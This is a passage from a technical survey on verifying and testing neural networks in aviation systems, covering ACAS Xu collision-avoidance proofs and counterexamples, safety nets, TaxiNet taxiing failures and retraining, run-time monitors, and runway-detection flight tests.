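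The networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard method could determine whether any input in the region produced a forbidden output. But each network has 300 units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex temporarily allows some units' values to violate the ReLU rule, then corrects them one unit at a time. It examines a unit's two cases separately only after correcting that unit five times. Determining the case for about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine it for all the rest.

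The researchers checked ten properties.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the network does not output "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
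| The same, if the intruder is moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all |
| Four properties of single networks, such as a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| With large vertical separation after a weak left turn, it advises only "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | False |

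The researchers accepted the 35 failures because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to the last property took about 11 hours to find and confirmed a disagreement with the table that they had already seen in simulations. They planned to correct the disagreement by retraining but did not report a second check.

Computers can now do this much faster. The ten properties are a benchmark in an annual competition, and the latest results are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark has 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes each, and tools prove some of them in seconds. Rounding is still a problem, because many tools treat arithmetic as exact while a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues note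 that a result very close to a property's limit can change with the details of the calculation, which is another reason to verify the version of the network that will be used in flight.

Proving the same properties faster would still not show that the drone avoids the intruder. The property about an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the two are less than a second apart. A strong turn would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the network can satisfy the property and an NMAC will still follow. Any turn satisfies the property, including one towards the intruder.

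### Searching backwards through whole encounters

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 networks in a closed loop under conditions that were easy for the system. The intruder flew straight, both aircraft kept a constant speed, the sensors had no errors, and the drone followed every advisory immediately and exactly. The analysis checked for an NMAC once a second.

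The analysis worked backwards from near mid-air collisions (NMACs). It divided all the possible NMAC states into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, then ran the networks to see whether they would have issued the advisory that led there. It discarded the earlier states in which the networks would not have issued that advisory, and repeated the step from the rest. If no states remained, the group was unreachable. If the program got back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it had found a complete path to an NMAC.

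To keep the number of states finite, the program rounded each state before giving it to the network. A path it found might therefore exist only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed the paths on the original networks. They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute.

In one encounter, a drone was flying at 114 feet per second and a much faster intruder was approaching from behind. From their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. After seven seconds, the system advised a weak right turn. It kept the drone turning right for the next 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, and induced an NMAC when the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

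None of the ten Reluplex properties applies to any second of that encounter. Four require the drone to fly at 980 feet per second or more, four require the aircraft to have almost exactly opposite headings, and two concern large vertical separation. One could write a new property for this situation, but it is hard to say which of the 54 seconds of advice should violate it. A gentle right turn may look reasonable at any one moment. The danger comes from each turn changing the next input, which leads to another turn.

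A different counterexample lasted 159 seconds. With about 17 seconds left, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone. At that point, the bearing given to the network jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause of the NMAC. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes the same suspected problem in its own networks. It suggests replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which do not jump, but does not test this.

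In three of the four counterexamples that Bak and Tran describe in detail, the intruder flies faster than 600 knots, the upper limit in the ACAS Xu standard. The 159-second encounter is within the limit, with an intruder at about 231 knots and a drone at 66. Encounters with slower intruders are also harder to find by chance. Bak and Tran ran 150 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude and found about one NMAC in every 88,000, but none with an intruder slower than 928 feet per second (about 550 knots).

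The backward search can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program found no path to an NMAC in the rounded system. The proof took 32 minutes. It does not cover the original networks, and it covers only a small part of the speed range in the standard, because 1,000 feet per second is about 592 knots.

### Storing the network's mistakes

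Retraining can correct errors, but it can also create new ones elsewhere. A safety net leaves the network unchanged and stores the right answer for every table point that the network gets wrong.

If a network is wrong at 0.5% of a table's one million points, an engineer can run it on every point and save the 5,000 exceptions with their correct advisories. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest table point. If that point is among the exceptions, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network, which is already known to be right at that point. The combined system therefore agrees with the table at all one million points.

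Now suppose the engineer retrains the network instead, which corrects 4,000 of the mistakes but introduces 500 new ones. That leaves 1,500, and the engineer has to run all one million points again to find them. Retraining is still useful, because a better network leaves fewer exceptions to store, but the safety net doesn't depend on its success.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* tests the method on two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) for turns and VerticalCAS (VCAS) for climbs and descents. Stefani and colleagues' coverage study also uses VCAS. The researchers tried many network designs. For the final version, they trained each network five times and kept the best. They trained and tested on the whole table, which would normally be a serious mistake, but here the network only has to memorise a fixed list of answers.

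| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table points | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per advisory | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

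(A MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.) The times are averages from a powerful desktop processor. An aircraft computer would be slower, and its engineers would need to know the longest possible time. Still, the system has one second for each advisory, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The memory savings are less convincing. The researchers compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for an ACAS Xu table, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. The safety nets also store only the best advisory at each point, not the scores. An advisory fits in one byte, so a plain list covering every point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net in each case. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, less than the plain list, but they have not built it.

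Discarding the scores also limits where the method can be used. ACAS Xu needs them to average over several possible situations when its sensor data is uncertain, and to combine the risks from several intruders. A safety net for the full system would have to reproduce the scores accurately enough for both purposes, and matching the best advisory would no longer be enough for a point to count as correct.

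Size is another obstacle. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. At the HCAS error rate, each network would have about 4.2 million exceptions. Storing the exceptions in the current format would take nearly 900 megabytes, more than the 512 megabytes in a recent flight management computer.

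The method also requires a table of the correct output for every possible input. Nobody could write one for a network that processes camera images of a runway, because there are far too many possible images.

### Between the points, and the table itself

The guarantee applies only at the table points. Between them, the system's behaviour is predictable because it rounds the input to the nearest point before consulting either the exceptions or the network, but that point's advisory may not suit the real situation. The HCAS table has points at distances of 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so rounding can place an intruder up to 4,000 feet too near or too far. Its bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can also shift an intruder at 40,000 feet up to about 3,100 feet to one side. The table that Julian and colleagues compressed also used the nearest point, so the problem is not limited to safety nets.

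A finer table would reduce the rounding but add points to store and check. A 2021 forerunner of the method avoided the problem by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes and trying to prove that the network's advisories were acceptable throughout each one, including the space between points. Any box without a proof went into the list of exceptions. The researchers did this only for aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds.

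Even perfect agreement with the table does not make the system safe. In the 10 million encounters that Julian and colleagues simulated, the table had 1,472 near mid-air collisions (NMACs), counting each encounter equally. A safety net would preserve the decisions that contributed to them and remove any improvements the network had made by accident. In one encounter, for example, a network turned the opposite way from the table and avoided an NMAC. Julian and colleagues also had to correct the table during their work because it often declared an encounter clear of conflict and then issued another alert.

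Bak and Tran did not report testing the table on their counterexamples, so it is unclear whether the table would also have turned the slow drone into the intruder's path. If so, a safety net would reproduce that collision exactly. Checking this requires a closed-loop test of the combined system, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* checks only the system's individual advisories. Bak and Tran's backward search may work for this test, since it was designed for systems that round their inputs.

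## TaxiNet: finding, diagnosing and correcting taxiing failures

A network that works from camera images has no table of intended outputs to check it against, so testers have to judge it by where the aircraft goes. Boeing's TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline, has become a standard case for this kind of test.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used the X-Plane flight simulator to search for failures in TaxiNet, trace their causes, retrain the network and test it again. At first Boeing did not tell its partners at the University of California, Berkeley, which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments.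 The published figures come from that copy, which behaved much like the original.

### From camera image to steering angle

The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the centreline. A conventional controller, written by hand, turns the two estimates into a steering angle. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule for a smaller version of the system:

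steering angle = −0.74 × cross-track error − 0.44 × heading error,

with distances in metres, angles in degrees and right counted as positive.

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, but the network mistakes a side stripe for the centreline and estimates that the aircraft is 4 metres too far right. The controller then steers the aircraft 3 degrees left, off the centreline.

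Boeing required TaxiNet to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. The researchers wanted to see whether it could recover from a bad position, so they let some runs start up to 8 metres away and relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

### Scoring a run

Like the miss distance in the ACAS X searches, a numerical score can guide falsification towards failures. The researchers wrote the requirement in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements with time limits. Each formula in this notation has a robustness score, ρ, which is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it does not. For the relaxed requirement, the score works out as

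ρ = 1.5 − D,

where D is the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline, in metres, between the 10th second and the end of the run.

An aircraft that starts 6 metres off the centreline, recovers in time and then strays no more than 0.9 metres scores +0.6. It scores −0.3 if it strays 1.8 metres at some point after the 10th second, and −10.5 if it ends up 12 metres away. Unlike the reward in the ACAS X searches, this score does not depend on how likely a run is.

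### Describing the tests in Scenic

The researchers described the tests in a programming language called Scenic. *Scenic* (2020) defines a scenario as a probability distribution over arrangements of objects. Each run of the program draws a value for everything in the scenario to produce a concrete scenario. The program for TaxiNet covered six parameters.

| Parameter | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Uniform from 6 am to 6 pm |
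| Rain | None with probability 2/3, otherwise uniform from 25% to 100% |
| Clouds | Six types, equally likely in dry weather; only compatible types in rain |
| Distance along the runway | Uniform from 0 to 2,000 metres |
| Distance from the centreline | Uniform up to 8 metres left or right |
| Heading | Uniform up to 30 degrees left or right |

The link between rain and clouds is what EASA calls a dependency. The researchers also chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds, so the task was possible in every run. An earlier version of the program placed a tyre mark on the runway, but the researchers removed the mark after finding that it had almost no effect.

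The VerifAI toolkit ran the tests. In its main loop, described by Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) in *VERIFAI*, the toolkit draws a value for each parameter and sends the set to the simulator. The simulator in these tests was X-Plane, which rendered the camera images and moved the aircraft while TaxiNet steered. A monitor then calculates ρ from the resulting path, and VerifAI stores ρ and the parameter values as a row in a table.

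The search therefore covers six numbers that describe a situation, instead of the 216,000 colour values in a 360-by-200-pixel image. Changing individual pixels can also fool a network, but may produce an image that no camera would take. A search over situations finds failures that people can recognise. Dreossi and colleagues, for instance, used VerifAI to test a self-driving car and found that its network missed traffic cones when the vehicle behind them was orange.

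VerifAI can draw the values at random or space them more evenly with a Halton sequence, which keeps placing new points in the largest gaps. For times between 6 am and 6 pm, a simple Halton sequence begins with noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am and 1:30 pm. Neither method uses earlier results, but VerifAI also has samplers that use them to move towards parameter values that have produced low scores.

### Where TaxiNet failed

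TaxiNet failed so often that random sampling was enough to find failures. It met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

To find out why, the researchers plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning. The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, the scores were much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm they were worse under a clear sky.

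Distance along the runway made little difference except for runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. For those runs the typical score fell to about −30, so the aircraft was more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed that another runway crosses at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated images did not show the centreline or edge markings clearly there.

Nobody had listed runway crossings as a parameter, but the tests revealed one because they varied the starting point along a real runway layout and the failures clustered in one place. This partly addresses the problem of conditions missing from an ODD. A simulator that reproduces an actual airport includes features the testers did not think of, and varying a simple parameter such as distance can reveal them. But the tests covered only one runway, so they could reveal only that runway's features.

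### Confirming the causes

TaxiNet's poor scores in dim morning light and at a crossing without clear markings were easy to explain. The afternoon failures were puzzling, because a clear sky at 2 pm gives a bright, sharp picture. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter, which would explain why TaxiNet did better in cloudy weather.

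They tested this explanation with a new scenario that had no clouds and one fixed starting position, so that only the time of day varied. They ran it once as usual and once with X-Plane's shadows switched off. The scores rose and fell sharply through the afternoon in the first run, but these fluctuations disappeared without shadows. Since everything else was the same, the shadow must have caused them.

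The evidence for the other two causes is weaker. Fremont and colleagues inferred them from the plots, the images and the map, and reported no experiment in which they brightened the early morning or repainted the markings at the crossing. Both explanations are plausible, but something else that differs at those times or in that place could have caused the failures. Some failures occurred at favourable times and places, often when the aircraft started at a sharp angle or far from the centreline.

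To find out which part of the system was at fault, the researchers repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the requirement, so they concluded that the network's errors had caused all of the failures.

This shows that the controller does not fail when its inputs are correct, but not how well it handles small errors in them. A controller that smoothed its inputs over several images might have handled some of the same mistakes. Retraining the network was a reasonable mitigation, but the experiment did not rule out improving the controller as well.

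### Retraining the network

The researchers first used the Scenic program to generate a completely new training set of the same size as the original, with one image from each sampled situation. They made one version with random sampling and another with a Halton sequence. For a third version, they changed the program to take half of the images from 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway, around the crossing, and 35% from the first 400 metres, where the retrained networks also had difficulty. The original program took 20% from each of these stretches.

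| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, weighted towards failures | 86% | 0.5% |

The broad new training sets removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, including the afternoon problem with shadows, but did not fix the failures at the crossing. After retraining on the weighted set, the aircraft rarely left the runway there any more, but it still typically strayed several metres, so a typical run at the crossing failed. The weighted network performed worse than the other two retrained networks over the rest of the runway.

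The researchers had worked out the weights from their plots. They then showed that VerifAI could find similar weights automatically using cross-entropy sampling. This method starts with a broad distribution, runs a batch of tests, and raises the probability of the values that were most common in the worst runs. It then draws the next batch from the new distribution.

Suppose the program divides the runway into ten sections of 200 metres, and a run has a 10% chance of starting in each. If 6 of the 10 worst runs start between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, the sampler might raise that section's probability halfway to 60%, from 10% to 35%, and lower the others to compensate. Before this study, Scenic programs always used a fixed distribution, so the researchers extended the language to let a sampler adjust chosen parameters between runs.

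They applied the method to the network with the random new training set. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had placed about 79% of starts between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 metres, and 5% in the first 200 metres. It found the crossing without anyone having to consult a map. However, a sampler that concentrates on one weakness tests little else, so it can't replace broad sampling.

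### When targeted images made the network worse

Fremont and colleagues also tried adding images to an existing training set. They took the network that had scored 82%, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it further. (Developers use a validation set to check progress during training.)

- With more images from the general program, 85% of runs met the requirement.
- With images from the distribution that cross-entropy sampling had learned, 82% did.
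- With images from around the crossing, only 73% did.

Adding pictures of the known failure therefore cost nine percentage points, while adding the same number of ordinary pictures gained three.

The large share of crossing images does not seem to explain the regression. In the general program, a tenth of the images come from the 200 metres around the crossing. Enlarging the set by 20% with images from that stretch raises the share to (10 + 20)/120, or 25%. The weighted set that produced the best network also took about 25% of its images from there. However, the best network trained on the weighted set from the start and had a general validation set, while the worst one had already trained on general images and had crossing images in its validation set too. The experiments did not test these differences separately, so the cause of the regression remains unclear.

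Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had a similar experience when they retrained a later version of TaxiNet. They collected images from situations that led the aircraft off a runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State and added them to the original training data. They repeated these images to give them more weight, while trying to keep enough ordinary images to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns new examples. After retraining, the set of starting conditions that led off the runway shrank by 20%. On a different runway, in Atlanta, the new network did better than the old one from some starting positions and worse from others. They link such losses to catastrophic forgetting.

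On the Atlanta runway, the retrained network also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature absent from the added images. Correcting failures at one airport did not prevent failures on a new layout at another.

### How much the improvement means

Some of the differences between the retrained networks are too small to matter. If each network had about 4,000 test runs, sampling error alone is about one percentage point either way, so 82% and 83% are indistinguishable. The gap between 83% and 86% is probably real for those particular networks. The shares of runs that left the runway, 0.6% and 0.5%, don't differ meaningfully, since they amount to about 24 and 20 runs. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is much too large to be explained by chance in the test runs. But the researchers report only one network for each training set, and training the same design twice can give different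 results.

The ranking also depends on how often the tests cover each part of the runway. In an invented example, network A passes 20% of runs near the crossing and 99% elsewhere, while network B passes 45% and 96%.

| Share of runs near the crossing | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 83.2% | 85.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 95.1% | 93.5% |

B is better if a fifth of runs start near the crossing, and A is better if only a twentieth do. An average pass rate can therefore hide a regression, so engineers should compare the old and new networks in each region.

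Another problem is that the first two retrained networks learned from the same Scenic program that generated the tests. The training and test images could differ, but they shared a runway, a simulator and a mix of weather. Part of the jump from 55% to 82% may therefore reflect a closer match between training and testing. That match is desirable if the program represents real operations, since EASA asks for representative data, but aircraft don't usually start taxiing 8 metres from the centreline at an angle of 30 degrees. The study also did not test the retrained networks on a second runway, so they may have learned what this crossing looks like rather than how to taxi over crossings in general.

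Even the best network failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They add that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not intended for deployment. Leaving the runway in 0.5% of 30-second runs means one excursion in about 100 minutes of simulated taxiing, although the difficult starting positions make this rate higher than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers suggest repeating the cycle, using more training images and trying a more complex network. Another option is to narrow the ODD by requiring the pilot to take over before every crossing, so that the network would not need to handle them.

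In a more recent approach, an algorithm chooses the training settings based on closed-loop simulation results. *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (Rasul and Yoon, 2026) applies this to a drone that finds a helipad by camera. The program sets how much to vary the size and brightness of the training images, retrains the network, simulates ten landings and uses the results to choose the next settings.

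After 25 rounds in clear midday conditions, the estimated chance of a successful landing with the best settings was 87% (95% interval 75% to 95%). At night, after 35 rounds, it was 82% (70% to 91%). Rasul and Yoon warn that such tuning can produce a network that works well only in the scenario it was tuned on. They varied the drone's starting position to reduce that risk, but they tuned separately for day and night and do not report how the daytime network performs at night.

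### Monitoring the network while it runs

A run-time monitor may catch failures that remain after retraining. It checks the network's inputs, outputs or internal values during operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, built a monitor from combinations of TaxiNet's internal values that were associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When an image produces such a combination, the system rejects it and takes another. After a set number of rejections in a row, it switches to a safe mode.

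The monitor accepted 82.1% of 11,108 test images. The researchers sorted headings into three groups (left, straight and right), and TaxiNet predicted the correct group for 70% of all images and 76% of the accepted ones. For position, which had five groups, it was correct for 62% of all images and 66% of the accepted ones.

To see how these errors would affect the aircraft, they replaced the camera and network with the error rates from these images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet reported a left heading 30.4% of the time and a right heading 2.1% of the time. A program called a model checker combined these rates with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft to calculate the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning more than 35 degrees. The monitor lowered both probabilities.

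The calculation assumes that image rejections are independent. With a limit of ten rejections, the chance of rejecting ten images in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But a low sun that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so long runs of rejections should be much more common. The calculation also assumes that the test images represent the conditions in service. Păsăreanu and colleagues list both assumptions as topics for future work.

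Chakraborty and colleagues trained their monitor on whether the aircraft would leave the runway instead of on the size of TaxiNet's errors, because some large errors did no harm while some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. They first calculated which starting conditions would take the aircraft off the runway within 10 seconds, at three times of day and in two kinds of weather. They then trained a second network to recognise images from those conditions. Comparing five separately trained copies of TaxiNet did not reliably warn of failures, because the copies sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

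Their analysis found that TaxiNet sometimes steered towards a stripe at the side of the runway in the morning. From the same position at night, it taxied correctly because the stripe was too dark to affect its steering. Shadows had little effect on this version, so the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues diagnosed was not common to every version of TaxiNet.

The researchers set the monitor to catch 99.5% of dangerous images. In tests on evening images, which were missing from its training data, it caught 99.2% on average across five runways. At San Francisco, one of two airports that were new to it, it caught 99.9% but raised a false alarm on more than a quarter of all images. A system with so many false alarms would spend much of its time in fallback mode.

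One fallback slows the aircraft by 0.01 metres per second for each image that the monitor flags. It cut the share of starting conditions that led the aircraft off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. At 25 images a second, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second would need 20 seconds and about 50 metres to stop even if the monitor flagged every image, so it is not surprising that many failures remained. Some of the improvement may come from the fact that the analysis covers only 10 seconds, since a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the runway edge.

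*GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a safety filter that protects against deliberate interference with the camera image. The filter calculates the range of positions the aircraft could be in, given a limit on the interference, and corrects the steering command if necessary. In one simulated example, the interference drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway, while the filter kept the aircraft on the runway from the same starting point. A single example is weak evidence of how often the filter would succeed. Each step took about 0.03 seconds on a desktop processor, fast enough for taxiing.

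### Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway

Simulations and monitors cannot rule out that an untested image could cause a failure. Katz and colleagues tried to rule this out with a proof about the whole control loop. It is hard to define the set of images the proof should cover, because nobody can list every picture that looks like a runway.

They solved this with a generator, a second neural network that produces runway images. They trained it on 10,000 X-Plane images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two values that represent other variation, such as which part of the dashed centreline is in view. Connecting the generator to the taxiing network gives a four-input network that existing tools can analyse.

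The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program calculated the range of steering angles that any generated image could cause, then used that range to work out which cells the aircraft could enter next. The researchers repeated this step to find everywhere the aircraft could go. The aircraft could not leave the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error was reasonably small. If it started within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reached a narrow region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that started near the edge and pointed outwards, which probably have no room to turn back.

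The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work, although these conditions caused many of the failures in the earlier tests. They also excluded extreme values of the two extra inputs, because the generator often produced distorted images there. The taxiing network in the proof is also much smaller than the original. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the network's input images shrank from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or from 216,000 numbers to 128.

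Researchers still use this small network as a test problem, and the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report includes a benchmark based on it. In the newest work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tried to improve the generator. They built an image model whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so that researchers could specify which conditions a proof covers. Its typical pixel error on new taxiing images was 21% lower than that of the earlier generator, which had about the same number of parameters. A version less than a quarter of that size was also more accurate than the earlier one.

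They applied their new proof method to emergency braking for cars rather than to taxiing. Others had already completed a proof for taxiing with the earlier generator. They trained their image model on simulated images, and they note that there is no formal guarantee that it matches the camera it replaces.

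## Tests in real aircraft: runway detection and the X-62A

The taxiing tests used simulated camera images, so their results are only as reliable as the simulator. Engineers can check the simulator by flying some of the scenarios in a real aircraft and comparing the results with its predictions. They fly only a small number because flight tests are slow and expensive, and pilots cannot safely fly the most dangerous scenarios. Two cases show what flight tests add: neural networks that find the runway during a landing approach, and machine-learning agents that have flown the X-62A, a US research jet, since December 2022.

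### Describing an approach

To compare a simulated approach with a real one, engineers have to describe both in the same terms. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides an open collection of runway images for such comparisons. Most are synthetic, and the rest are hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings. The program that generates the synthetic images can calculate where the runway's corners appear in each one, so these images need no hand labelling.

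The second version, *LARD 2.0*, describes each image by six parameters and limits them as follows.

| Parameter | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the threshold (the start of the runway) | 280 to 6,000 metres |
| Angle to the side of the centreline, seen from the threshold | Up to 3 degrees either way |
| Angle of the descent path | 1.8 to 5.2 degrees |
| Pitch | 15 degrees nose-down to 5 degrees nose-up |
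| Roll | Up to 30 degrees beyond 4,500 metres, 15 degrees down to 2,500 metres, and 10 degrees closer in |
| Heading relative to the runway | Up to 24 degrees either way, or 18.5 degrees within 2,500 metres |

Because the position limits are angles, the permitted space narrows as the aircraft gets closer to the runway. Three degrees to the side is 314 metres at the far end of the approach but 15 metres at the near end.

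A scenario file stores the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway, the date and time, and the camera's field of view. The researchers took about 980 runways at 260 busy airports and, for each runway, drew ten random positions in each of three distance bands, which gives about 29,400 scenarios. Dividing each parameter into ten bins gives a million combinations, of which these scenarios could cover at most 3%. Each scenario is also a single image, so the network's errors cannot affect the next image.

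The file allows for any time of day, but the published images show only good weather because some of the image sources cannot simulate night or bad weather. The collection therefore cannot test the landing into a low sun. The researchers plan to use flight simulators to add varied weather and lighting.

### The same runways from five image sources

The researchers rendered the scenarios with three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS), which are based on satellite pictures, and two flight simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). After they removed unusable images, such as those with missing runway markings or a camera below ground, about 110,000 remained. They trained one network on each source, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five. The test images came from airports absent from the training data.

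The network trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. Training on Google Earth transferred best, and training on all five sources gave the best average. These results call for caution about any network trained in one simulator, including the versions of TaxiNet trained on X-Plane images.

However, these experiments did not include real photographs. The closest substitute is to train a network on four of the five image sources and test it on the fifth. Networks trained this way did nearly as well as the one trained on all five. This is encouraging, but all five sources could share a weakness, such as lacking lens glare. There is little public evidence on how well landing networks transfer from synthetic to real images. *LARD 2.0* notes that most work on vision-based landing relies on private data or a single simulator.

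The same study also tested detection outside the ODD. The researchers labelled a runway "Extended ODD" if at least one parameter of the aircraft's approach was beyond its normal range but none was beyond twice the limit. A network trained only on runways inside the ODD still detected 4,632 of 8,178 Extended ODD runways (57%), while a network trained on both groups detected 95%. The second network scored lower on runways inside the ODD (0.63 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect) because its extra detections counted as false alarms.

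A detection therefore does not show that the aircraft is inside the ODD, and the system needs a separate check. *LARD 2.0* mentions one by Valentin and colleagues, whose landing system estimates the uncertainty of its outputs and uses a monitoring method from satellite navigation. A satellite receiver can use more satellites than it needs and reject a position if their signals are inconsistent. Runway corners allow a similar check because four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. A misplaced corner will usually make the coordinates inconsistent with any single position and attitude. The check is weaker against an error that moves all four corners consistently, such as when the network detects a parallel taxiway instead of the runway.

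### Eighteen approaches in Florida

In March 2021, the FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean flight-tested a landing guidance system that uses a neural network. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the year-long project. The FAA released the report in May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). The neural network finds the runway in a camera image, conventional software converts the result into a position, and a filter combines successive estimates. The researchers considered using the system either to assist a pilot or to land with full autonomy.

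They mounted the camera on an experimental Cessna 182 and made two flights, with FAA researchers present. The summary reports 18 approaches, but the appendix lists 20, 11 from the first flight and 9 from the second. Some were standard landings and others were robustness tests. According to AVweb, the system identified both runways from its training data and unfamiliar ones.

The second flight included difficult light. The camera had a fixed aperture and could expose each image for no more than 5 milliseconds, so its pictures were darker than the scene looked to people. A simulator would not reproduce this unless it modelled the camera's exposure limit. In other images, trees hid the corners of the runway, a problem that is easy to overlook when the simulated airport has no trees near the threshold.

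Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. This is mainly the developer's own assessment, since Daedalean's staff wrote the report. Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how long the network's errors persisted from one image to the next. Averaging successive estimates won't remove a persistent error, and the thousands of images from one approach may amount to only a few independent tests.

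The project was also meant to inform FAA policy. The researchers compared EASA's W-shaped process with the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that the process can lead to performance guarantees for a system with a learned component. They describe their safety assessment as limited in scope.

FAA research has since moved to level A, the most demanding assurance level, which EASA says it will initially refuse for learned components. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to following a prescribed development process. Under this approach, an applicant argues that the system's definition captures what people want from it, that the system matches the definition, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm.

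### How a small angle becomes a large error

A worked example shows how a flight test can reveal a gap between simulator and aircraft. Suppose the simulator assumes that the camera points exactly forward, but on the real aircraft the mount has twisted by 0.2 degrees. That shifts the runway by about 3 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. If the software works out the aircraft's sideways position from the direction in which the camera sees the threshold, then

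sideways error = distance × tan(angular error).

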